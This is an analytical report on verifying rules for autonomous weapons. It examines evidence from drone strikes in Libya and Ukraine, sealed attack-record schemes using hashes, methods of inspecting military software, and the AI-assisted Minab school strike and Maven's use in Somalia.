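The best-known accusation of an autonomous attack came from Libya, where Türkiye was helping the Government of National Accord in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. In a report dated 8 March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) said that during an offensive the Tripoli government had announced on 27 March 2020, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

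Because of the word "or", the sentence would be true even if large piloted drones had done all the hunting. "Remotely engaged" also fits a piloted attack at least as well as an autonomous one. The remark about the data connection concerns how the weapons were programmed, and the panel did not say how it knew which mode was on in any attack. In its account of the campaign, it gave no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike. For that part of the report, it cited confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published studies, its own analysis and social-media commentary, without saying which of them supported the sentence about autonomy.

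Later accounts have often been more definite than the report. Even Kallenborn, who is careful elsewhere, summarises it as alleging that a Kargu-2 hunted down retreating soldiers, and leaves out the alternative the report gave.

The panel did reach a clear finding about the drone's arrival. Its table of violations lists a transfer of Kargu-2s to the Tripoli government's forces, identified on 27 May 2020, and names Türkiye as responsible. The transfer broke the UN arms embargo on Libya, a binding rule that also prohibited supplying ordinary weapons such as rifles. The same table lists a Harpy, a much clearer example of an autonomous weapon, identified that April.

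The report is dated almost a year after the offensive began. The panel and its confidential sources held the evidence, so outsiders could not check the claim about autonomy. Ismail Demir, who headed Türkiye's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems could use the technology. His two statements are consistent with each other and with the panel's account of the fighting.

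### The V2U in Ukraine

Investigators had more hardware to examine from the V2U, a Russian winged attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published an analysis of its components. The drone carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese-made board. HUR said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

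Accounts conflicted, however, on whether an operator could take control after launch. The disagreement matters because a control link requires little equipment. A drone with an ordinary mobile-phone modem might use it only to report its position, or to send a pilot video and receive commands when it has a signal. It might also fly autonomously for most of the journey and let a pilot approve the target at the end. The computer and camera would be the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, investigators would need to read the communications software and find out what passed through the modem on the day of the attack.

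HUR's finding was about a type of drone rather than one strike, so there is no attack from which to measure the delay. HUR also held the wreckage, and it is the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

In his July 2026 interview, Beskrestnov said that the system on the new Molniyas looked very similar to the V2U, which the Russians had been trying to test for several years. (The English text calls it the "B2U", evidently because the Cyrillic letter for V looks like a B.) He believed that they had succeeded in training the network and were now moving it to a cheap, mass-produced drone. A visual resemblance is weak evidence about software, but it gave investigators an idea of what to look for.

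### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a simple plywood aircraft with a warhead, which a pilot normally flies by radio. On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov published a picture of what he said was an autonomous version. He warned that Russia had begun using it on a large scale around the city of Zaporizhzhia, and that drone detectors would no longer protect people (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*).

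Three days later, Russian drones attacked a petrol station there. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), published the same day, reported two dead and nine wounded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) lists three dead: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

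Ukrainian officials described the weapon within days of the attack. On 7 July Beskrestnov said these drones had no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation. By 9 July the head of the regional administration had announced the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya. But the public case that such a drone caused the three deaths came only on 24 August, seven weeks after the attack, when the *New York Times* published an investigation.

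The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the article, explains why they thought the drones were autonomous. The drone that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators found unencrypted Jetson Orin computers inside them and examined the terrain images used for navigation and the code showing what kinds of objects the drones had been trained to attack.

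According to this account, operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left it to choose the final target there, probably a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone instead failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The signs support one another better here than in the earlier cases. Six pilots could have flown the six drones, so the number is weak evidence, but the radio silence and missing antennas make radio control very unlikely. A fibre-optic link could explain both, although none of the accounts mentions a spool. The object classes in the code are hard to explain if the drone was only meant to fly to a fixed point. Together, these findings are strong evidence that Russia was sending drones over Zaporizhzhia that could find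 targets without human help.

The case about this strike is weaker, partly because it is unclear which drone's computer the investigators read. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Officials said the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was readable, and Tom's Hardware mentions modules "recovered from this attack", which might include modules from other drones in the group. The Insider refers to Jetson modules in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". The drone that killed the three people may well have carried the same equipment, but the public evidence for that comes largely from other drones.

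The drone's choice of target is also inferred. If it had dived into a propane tank, the impact would at least have been consistent with the class list. Because it hit a wall on the way, the point of impact is almost no evidence of what the software had selected, or whether it had selected anything yet. A log of the network's detections might settle the question, but there is no mention of one in the accounts.

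It is also unclear what counts as choosing a target. A person apparently picked the petrol station, and the software was to pick an object inside it. Russia could argue that the station was the target and that the computer only found an aim point, much as a missile might look for a building's door. The opposing argument is that nobody had picked out a particular tank, and the software would have had to recognise one by its class. The Geneva experts' definition is based on capability and would probably cover this Molniya either way, but the difference might decide the case under a rule about how armies use such weapons.

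No binding rule on autonomy applies to Russia, so any legal charge over the strike would rest on the general laws of war. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military target, and investigators cannot tell from the recovered code whether the attackers had reason to think this one was a military target. The collision with the apartment building may matter more legally than the choice of a tank at the station. If commanders sent an experimental drone over a city knowing that it could not reliably avoid buildings, they may have failed to take feasible precautions. Evidence of what the commanders knew would be in Russian test results, which Ukrainian investigators are unlikely to recover from the wreckage.

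The deaths, which several headlines called a first, may be a first only for Russian weapons. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) makes a broader claim, that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. In June, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relayed a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said ten of its autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. The manufacturer had a commercial reason to publicise what its drones could do.

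### How governments and companies reacted

Nvidia examined the newspaper's photographs and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The company denied selling the module in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer it widely and said it could not track each device after sale. Nvidia's confirmation is valuable because it came from outside the Ukrainian government. It establishes which computer was in the photographed drones but does not show what the computer did.

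The hardware also gave investigators a supply trail. On 12 August HUR had reported the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Markings dated the module to March 2025, well after Western governments restricted such exports to Russia. According to The Insider, Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Investigators can use that trail to support a sanctions complaint without proving which mode a drone was in.

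The UN and the Red Cross published an appeal for new rules the day after the *Times* article. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that they urged bans and restrictions. They had probably been preparing the appeal for more than a day, so it cannot be treated simply as a reaction to the strike.

On 7 September, nine weeks after the attack, UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by the reports of the deaths and joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He also mentioned reported Ukrainian tests of such weapons, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). That was fair, since Meduza notes that Fedorov had publicly described tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, with no reported deaths.

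Türk said the deaths happened "last month", meaning August, when the report appeared. AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Japanese, correctly dates them to 6 July. The error is small, but a government could use it to dispute the accusation. Farge wrote for Reuters that the agency had not independently verified the reports and that Russia's diplomatic mission did not immediately respond. None of these reactions was a formal finding that Russia had broken a rule.

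### Where the evidence runs out

An attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it works as intended. Investigators therefore learn most from duds, test flights and drones that were shot down, which may not be typical of the ones that killed people. A developer might update the software every week, so a drone recovered on Monday could run a different version from one that exploded on Friday. A recovered drone may also be rigged to explode. Beskrestnov said that the Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit to detonate it when someone opened the top cover. Such a trap can kill the investigator as well as destroy the data.

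Encryption would have hidden much of the evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case. The Ukrainians could read the terrain images and the object classes because the Russians had left them unprotected, and Kallenborn expects sophisticated military drones to be harder to read. Protecting the storage on a small computer is not difficult. When the Ukrainians published their findings, they also showed Russian developers what to hide. A government that wants to prove a violation has to reveal at least some of what it knows, even though staying quiet could help its army keep learning from captured drones.

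Dependence on one side's account is harder to fix by technical means. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials held the wreckage, controlled access to it and explained what the code meant. They have an obvious interest in foreign sympathy and tighter controls on chips. Ukraine has its own autonomous weapons programme, which gives them some reason not to exaggerate how terrible such weapons are but does not make them impartial. Outside specialists could help. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace drone components, but to check a claim about targeting they would also need an early, complete copy of the memory and a record of where the wreck was found and who had handled it. The UN panel in Libya was independent, but it cited no flight data in its account of the fighting.

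Even with full access to a wreck, investigators may learn only what the weapon could do, not whether it chose its own target. The autonomous Molniya is an unusually easy case because it has no control link, so no pilot could have taken over. If a drone has both a control link and autonomous software, its owner can claim that a person chose every target. Keeping the link could therefore help an army conceal its use of autonomy.

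## Could sealed records prove that a human ordered each attack?

When a drone can attack either on a pilot's order or by itself, a treaty could require its owner to keep proof of the orders. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) sketched how this might work in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the scheme with some changes.

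The treaty they had in mind would allow remotely operated weapons but require an accountable person to select each target and order each attack. The draft under discussion in Geneva is less strict.

### Why inspectors cannot settle it beforehand

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But by 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann thought it was too late to expect them to give up these weapons.

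If a treaty bans only autonomous attacks, inspectors would have to read the aircraft's software, which armies would probably refuse to allow. Even if an army agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, it could load a different version the same evening.

Gubrud and Altmann expected outsiders to notice large programmes, since a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing. That assumption was safer in 2013 than it is now, because Russia has since tested autonomous drones during a war, among many piloted ones.

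Armies are unlikely to accept live monitoring either, so under the scheme they record each attack when it happens and show inspectors the recording later. The difficulty is making sure nobody edits it in between.

### How the records work

The scheme guards against editing with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always produces the same code, and the slightest change produces a completely different one. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a video from its code or to make a second video with the same code. An army can therefore hand over the code straight away and keep the video secret. If it later produces an altered video, that video's code will not match the one it handed over.

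A recorder at the control station stores the video and other data the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. In the 2013 version, the operator and the commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon will not work without the keys. The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire. A second recorder on the weapon logs when the weapon fires a gun or launches a missile. The army keeps both "black boxes".

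Each black box is paired with a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to examination. The glass box at the control station computes a hash of the recording and attaches the time of the order. Right after the attack, it sends the hash and time to the glass box on the weapon, which stores them with a hash of the weapon's own data and the time of firing. The station's hash stored on the weapon is evidence that the two were in contact, and the time of the order must be earlier than the time of firing.

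A treaty organisation collects the codes during inspections of bases or through a secure connection. Months later it can ask for the original recordings, recompute their hashes and check whether they match the codes.

Suppose that on 12 March a drone armed with a missile is circling above a road.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:05:20 | The station begins its attack record while the operator watches an artillery gun on the screen |
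| 14:05:31 | The operator puts the cursor on the gun and selects it |
| 14:05:52 | The commander agrees, and the operator gives the order to fire |
| 14:05:54 | The drone launches its missile, and its glass box notes the time |
| 14:06:10 | The station closes the record, computes the hash and sends the code to the drone |
| 14:06:11 | The drone's glass box stores the code |
| 2 April | Inspectors visit the base and copy the codes from both glass boxes |
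| 15 September | The treaty organisation picks this attack and requests the originals |
| 22 September | The army delivers them, and auditors find that the hashes match |

The auditors then watch the recording, which shows that the gun was visible before the operator selected it and that 21 seconds passed between the selection and the order. They also check that the order came before the launch. The gap was only two seconds, so the clocks have to be accurate. If the drone's clock had been three seconds slow, the missile would appear to have launched before the order.

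### Weapons that do not come back

A drone that explodes on its target cannot bring its glass box back to base, as the drone in the example does. For these weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack and that the station compute both hashes. This preserves the data, but the second record is no longer independent because equipment at the same station produces both hashes. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

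The gap is serious because drones of this kind carry out so many of the attacks in Ukraine, and their radio links tend to fail near the target, where jamming is strongest. If a pilot locks on to a truck and the link drops a kilometre away, the station has a good record of the pilot choosing that truck but none of the last kilometre, when the software might have switched to a different vehicle. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. That claim is too strong, because the pilot's video would show the truck, but it is right about the last kilometre and about drones that never had a link.

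The scheme would also help with drones that have no link. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no means of receiving an order. If Russia had belonged to such a treaty, the organisation could have asked it for the record of a person selecting the target, and Russia would have had no genuine record to give. Investigators would not have needed to reconstruct what a destroyed computer had done. They would still have had to establish that the drones were Russian, and Russia could have said that the enemy had bombed the control station and the recording was lost. Armies do lose equipment in wars, so a treaty would have to say when a missing record counts as a violation.

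### Defensive systems with an automatic mode

Some weapons have to act faster than people can. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles at close range, can fire automatically. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about seven seconds, which leaves a person little time to select a target and confirm the order.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such systems only if they protect a place or vehicle with people in it, have a human supervisor, and never fire automatically at human beings. When there is time for a human decision, the system would also have to wait for one until safety required it to fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one standard of control can fit every weapon, and think milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems.

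The 2013 paper would still require safeguards on exempt weapons to verify that an accountable commander and operator were in charge. For a Phalanx, a useful record would presumably show who switched on the automatic mode, how long it stayed on, and what the gun fired at. Without a record of the targets, an army could call a weapon defensive and use it for something else. In 2024, Altmann still listed these systems among the subjects that needed research.

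### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the recording is the one the glass box sealed, but not that the recording was truthful. If an army staged a scene in which an operator appeared to order an attack, the glass box would seal it as reliably as a real one. Data from the weapon makes staging harder, because the staged recording has to match its times and events. Footage from the defenders or from satellites makes it harder still, because the army does not control that footage and may not know it exists.

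The proof also depends heavily on how soon the codes leave the army's control. In the example, they stayed at the base for three weeks, protected only by the tamper-proofing of the glass boxes. Altmann suggests that control stations could copy their codes to a national server, from which the organisation would download them more often. Daily downloads would make the exposure much shorter. But the server would belong to the state, so inspectors would still want to compare its list with the codes in the boxes.

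Governments may also distrust each other's hash standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes using similar codes in declarations of nuclear warheads, notes that Russia may prefer its own standard while the United States uses SHA-256. It suggests using both together, so that the seal holds as long as either remains secure.

The treaty organisation could audit the records of randomly chosen attacks, which would detect widespread falsification much more reliably than a single false record. Suppose an army records 10,000 attacks in a year and falsifies 100 of the records. If auditors examine 200 at random, they have about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one false record. If they recognise a false record only half the time, their chance of catching the army falls to about 63 per cent. If the army falsified only one record, perhaps for the attack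 that mattered most, even auditors who recognised every false record would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

Auditors cannot find attacks that left no record, since they choose from the list of recorded ones. For these, the scheme relies on challenges, in which the organisation asks about an attack it has learned of in some other way. Altmann suggests collecting reports from witnesses and searching the internet. He also lists possible signs of autonomy, such as unusually fast reactions and swarms that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could steer. Such observations are often weak evidence, but they only have to justify asking for the record.

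The scheme would also make wreckage more useful as evidence. Gubrud and Altmann would have states register every remotely operated weapon with the organisation. If investigators recovered an unregistered drone, they could show that its owner had broken that rule without having to prove anything about its software. An army that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would therefore need a second, undeclared fleet and crews who kept quiet about it. The 2013 paper would legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations, though few are likely to do so in the middle of a war.

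### Does pressing a button show control?

An operator can press a button without making much of a decision. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the US military directive on autonomous weapons, which defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. They asked whether the operator would have to move a cursor over the target, or if saying "Go" would be enough when the machine displayed only one target.

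Under the proposed standard, the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the likely harm without relying on a machine's assessment. If the information is inadequate, the commander must hold fire. When there are several possible targets, the operator may have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. The standard also excludes reliance on "preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, that could rule out most modern video, because cameras routinely process an image before anyone sees it.

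Sealed records would help auditors to apply a standard of this kind. If one operator approved forty software recommendations in ten minutes, each record would look valid, but together they would show an average of fifteen seconds per approval. Investigators could hardly learn that from wreckage. Auditors still could not tell whether an operator who looked at the screen for twenty seconds was thinking about the target. They also could not always be sure who gave the approval, since an operator could lend a key to a colleague. The 2013 paper concedes that it is difficult to prove that a command was the act of a particular person.

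The recording at the control station also begins late in the process, when software may already have sorted through a hundred vehicles and shown the operator one. The problem grows when several machines share the work. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a military network one sensor may find a target, another component may confirm it and a third may attack it, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. The scheme is designed for one station and one weapon, and a glass box on each would miss much of what led to an attack by such a network.

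More fundamentally, the scheme verifies a rule that most of the powerful military states have not accepted. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS requires "context-appropriate" control, not a human order for each attack. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon throughout its use. American policy is also looser than the rule. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an American requirement that weapons complete their attacks within the time the commander intended, or else stop or seek further human input. A weapon could satisfy that requirement while choosing several targets itself.

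The same technology could check a looser rule. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep people responsible for autonomous weapons. A glass box could seal such a directive before launch, including the permitted area, duration, target types and number of attacks. Auditors could later compare these limits with what the weapon did. This would suit jammed missions, where, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, only decisions made before launch remain relevant to liability. The comparison would not show whether the weapon recognised its target correctly, and it would depend on flight data that a one-way drone may never send back.

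### Secrecy and the year's delay

Altmann expects the organisation to request the originals once they no longer matter to the fighting. The delay could be months, though probably not much more than a year. In the earlier deterrence model, with an even chance of punishment, a violator ends up 13 points ahead if others take a year to detect the breach. An audit that late may establish what happened, but it would do little to deter a government that expects to win the war before then.

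Armies have reasons to want the delay. A video can reveal where a drone was flying, what its cameras could see and how the crew recognised a hidden gun. The position of an artillery battery may be useless to the enemy within days, but the quality of a camera may matter for years. In a four-year war, an army may object to handing over its recordings after one year.

The codes could be useful earlier than the videos. If stations uploaded them every day, the organisation could soon see whether any code existed for the time of a disputed attack. On a busy front there might be dozens of codes for the same few minutes, and since a code contains a time and a hash but no place, the organisation could not tell which belonged to the attack. A treaty could require the army to identify the matching code within, say, a week and hand over the video later. The army would then be committed to one recording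 before it knew what other evidence might appear. If it could not identify a code, other governments would have grounds for suspicion within days, although a broken recorder could also explain the missing code.

Early access to the codes creates a security risk, because the times attached to them would show an enemy who stole the database how often each control station attacked and at what hours. Altmann writes that a stolen database would give an enemy no useful intelligence, but that is true only of the hashes themselves. The stations could seal the times inside the hash as well, but then the organisation could not use them for a quick check.

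The army might also reveal only part of a recording. The 2013 paper describes a scenario in which a state discloses selected details to an inquiry, perhaps from an encrypted record. But a single hash can confirm only a complete file. To let an army release ten seconds of video and withhold the rest, the glass box would have to hash each short piece separately in advance.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a newer technique, could reduce the conflict further. They convince someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes using them to show that changes in a country's warhead records followed the treaty's rules. An army could perhaps use the same method to prove, almost immediately, that an order came before a launch and that registered keys were in place. But somebody would still have to watch the video to judge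 whether the operator had made a real decision, and that part of the audit would have to wait until the army was willing to release the video.

### A scheme without a prototype

Altmann sees no great technical obstacle to keeping such records. Armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, the necessary software is widely available, and he expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. The cost estimate is convincing for large drones, but for drones that cost a few hundred dollars, it depends on putting most of the equipment in the control station.

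He also says the scheme needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. He suggests starting with simulations and then running hardware trials with governments, as Britain and Norway did in their joint work on verifying nuclear disarmament. Nobody appears to have published a test or prototype since he wrote that in 2024.

Governments have shown little interest in sealed attack records. Altmann quotes an American national commission on AI, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it. SIPRI (2025) reports that in 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to monitor the use of autonomous weapons and to make every use attributable. Neither recommendation amounts to support for sealed records. UNODA, the UN's disarmament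 office, lists side events on procurement, legal scenarios and investors at the 2026 expert meetings, but none advertised as being about verification or attack records. The closest official language is the traceability requirement in the July 2026 draft. The December draft had lacked this requirement, and the ICRC wanted to keep it.

The organisation that would collect the codes does not exist either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at the November conference Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. New bodies of this kind have also become rare. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

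States could begin sealing records without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure and confirm on request that a recording was authentic. An army that expected false accusations would have a reason to join, because it could answer them with a recording it had sealed before anyone complained. But no treaty would require armies to join, so those planning to use autonomous weapons could stay out without breaking any rule.

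## Can prohibited AI be found in software, command systems or data centres?

A treaty might also restrict software that never leaves a headquarters, or that is installed in a drone still in its crate. The craters from a missile campaign would look the same whether a program or officers had chosen all the targets. To find such a breach, inspectors would have to examine the machines, or outsiders would have to infer it from what the army hit.

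### Inspecting part of a machine

A drone is a collection of subsystems for navigation, fuel, weapon release and so on. Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that inspectors only need to know whether AI can command the subsystems that a treaty reserves for people. States would open those subsystems to inspectors as "verification zones" and keep the rest closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. Experts have often assumed instead that inspectors would need to read all of a drone's software, because a program hidden anywhere in it might control the weapon.

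An inspector of a missile-carrying drone would start at the weapon-release unit and trace every path an instruction could take to reach it. If the order to fire can come only from the operator's radio, and the radio is also open to inspection, AI elsewhere in the drone cannot fire the missile. If any path leads back into a quarantine zone, the inspector has to assume that AI could fire the missile.

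Engineers could close such a path by removing the physical connection. They could also install a "verification checkpoint", a short program that accepts instructions only from approved sources and is simple enough for an inspector to read. Mittelsteadt suggests that some checkpoints could let a navigation AI send targeting coordinates but not the order to fire. A person would then give that order, but the software might have chosen the target. A treaty that required a person to select each target would need a stricter checkpoint.

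Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of today's weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way, that checkpoints might slow the weapons down, and that opening any software to foreigners helps hackers. He also expects states to keep the operating system secret and accepts it as a "black box". But an operating system normally controls the memory and messages of every program that runs on it, so a secret one could let an order bypass the checkpoint. To prevent this, the checkpoint would probably need a small computer of its own.

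The method suits large drones better than cheap ones that explode when they hit their targets. A Molniya, for example, has no missile to release, so whatever steers the aircraft also controls the weapon. The verification zone would therefore have to include the camera, navigation software and flight controls, which are most of what an army wants to hide.

Inspectors could avoid reading code by looking for AI chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel and move data quickly to and from memory. Mittelsteadt recommended this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. He was more hopeful about checking expensive weapons this way, partly because McKinsey had forecast that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be types made only for AI. But the Jetson modules in Russia's drones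 use a graphics processor, which a piloted drone may also carry.

### Checking that nothing changed afterwards

Mittelsteadt's main proposal for catching changes made after the inspectors leave is to hash the code and compare the hashes at each visit. The sealed-record scheme likewise hashes recordings of attacks.

The comparison shows that the software has changed but not how. A programmer who corrects a battery gauge changes the hash as completely as one who adds target selection, so an army that updates its drones every week would need inspectors every week. Inspectors also have to be sure that they are hashing the program the drone runs. A drone could be built to keep a copy of the approved code and hash that instead. Mittelsteadt imagines a device that regularly broadcasts the hash to observers, but the same trick would defeat it unless the observers could trust the device's hardware.

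Another option is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people cannot read it but computers can still run it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the software they find later. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that the best techniques then available took about a day to crack. Even if nobody cracked the copy, it would still run, so a foreign government could run it repeatedly to look for weaknesses.

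The most unusual proposal uses the faint radio waves that circuits emit as they run, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal pattern and alert inspectors to an unfamiliar one. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Mittelsteadt's conclusion that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt" is too confident because, as he acknowledges, ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming alter the emissions. If sensors on 2,000 drones each gave a false alarm one day in a hundred, inspectors would have about 20 false alarms to investigate every day.

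| Method | What inspectors need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Code and wiring of the units that control force | A secret operating system gets round the checkpoint |
| Chip inspection | A look at the circuit boards | Small networks run on ordinary chips, and piloted drones carry AI chips |
| Hashing | A hash of the code that is really running | Routine updates change it, or the machine hashes an old copy |
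| Obfuscation | A scrambled but working copy | Somebody unscrambles it |
| Emission monitoring | A sensor on every machine | Wear and jamming set off false alarms |

### The school in Minab

Outsiders can examine a drone more easily than the targeting software in a headquarters. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The missile debris could help show who fired, but not how the school got onto the target list.

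Most of what the public knows about the list comes from leaks. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Staff entered the site, along with other candidates, into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

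People had missed several chances to correct the record. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The US command for the Middle East had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the launch.

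Without the leaks, outsiders could have established that the building was a school and that the attackers either didn't know or didn't care. They could not have told whether Maven or an officer with a spreadsheet had put it on the target list, because the old data would have misled both. The pace of the bombing would not have settled this either. Even at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, people could have checked each target, because 50 teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each and planners may have started weeks earlier. Outsiders learned only from Bloomberg's sources that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes.

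Knowing that the attackers used Maven would not have helped much. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. Useful evidence would show what the system displayed about this site, who looked at that information and for how long.

The participants' statements are consistent with several explanations. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence. This suggests that the earlier version lacked such a feature, but not that it malfunctioned. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus thinks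 a person made the final decision. That is his own assessment, but it fits Bloomberg's account. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too heavily on the software.

The UN mission did not need to determine what the AI had done to reach a legal conclusion. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. Accounts differ on which crime. Torpey describes an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the mission on directing an attack at a civilian object. These findings rest on the binding law of war. No treaty specifically restricts Maven, and it is not an autonomous weapon because it does not launch anything. If a future treaty required a person to check every target that software recommends, inspectors would need the records that the Pentagon has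 not released.

Members of Congress have not obtained the findings either. They demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters, and one congressman gave the Pentagon until 26 October to provide a release date. The Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, although some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the missiles were American.

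### Early Maven strikes in Somalia

If a single strike reveals so little, a large number of strikes might reveal a pattern. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the British monitoring group Airwars, looked for one in Somalia, where American forces began using an early version of Maven in December 2017. That version searched drone video for people and vehicles. The number of strikes it assisted is classified, so the study compared all alleged American strikes in the two years before its arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures:

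| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. The minimum toll rose from about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven to 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance, because with numbers this small, a rise that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

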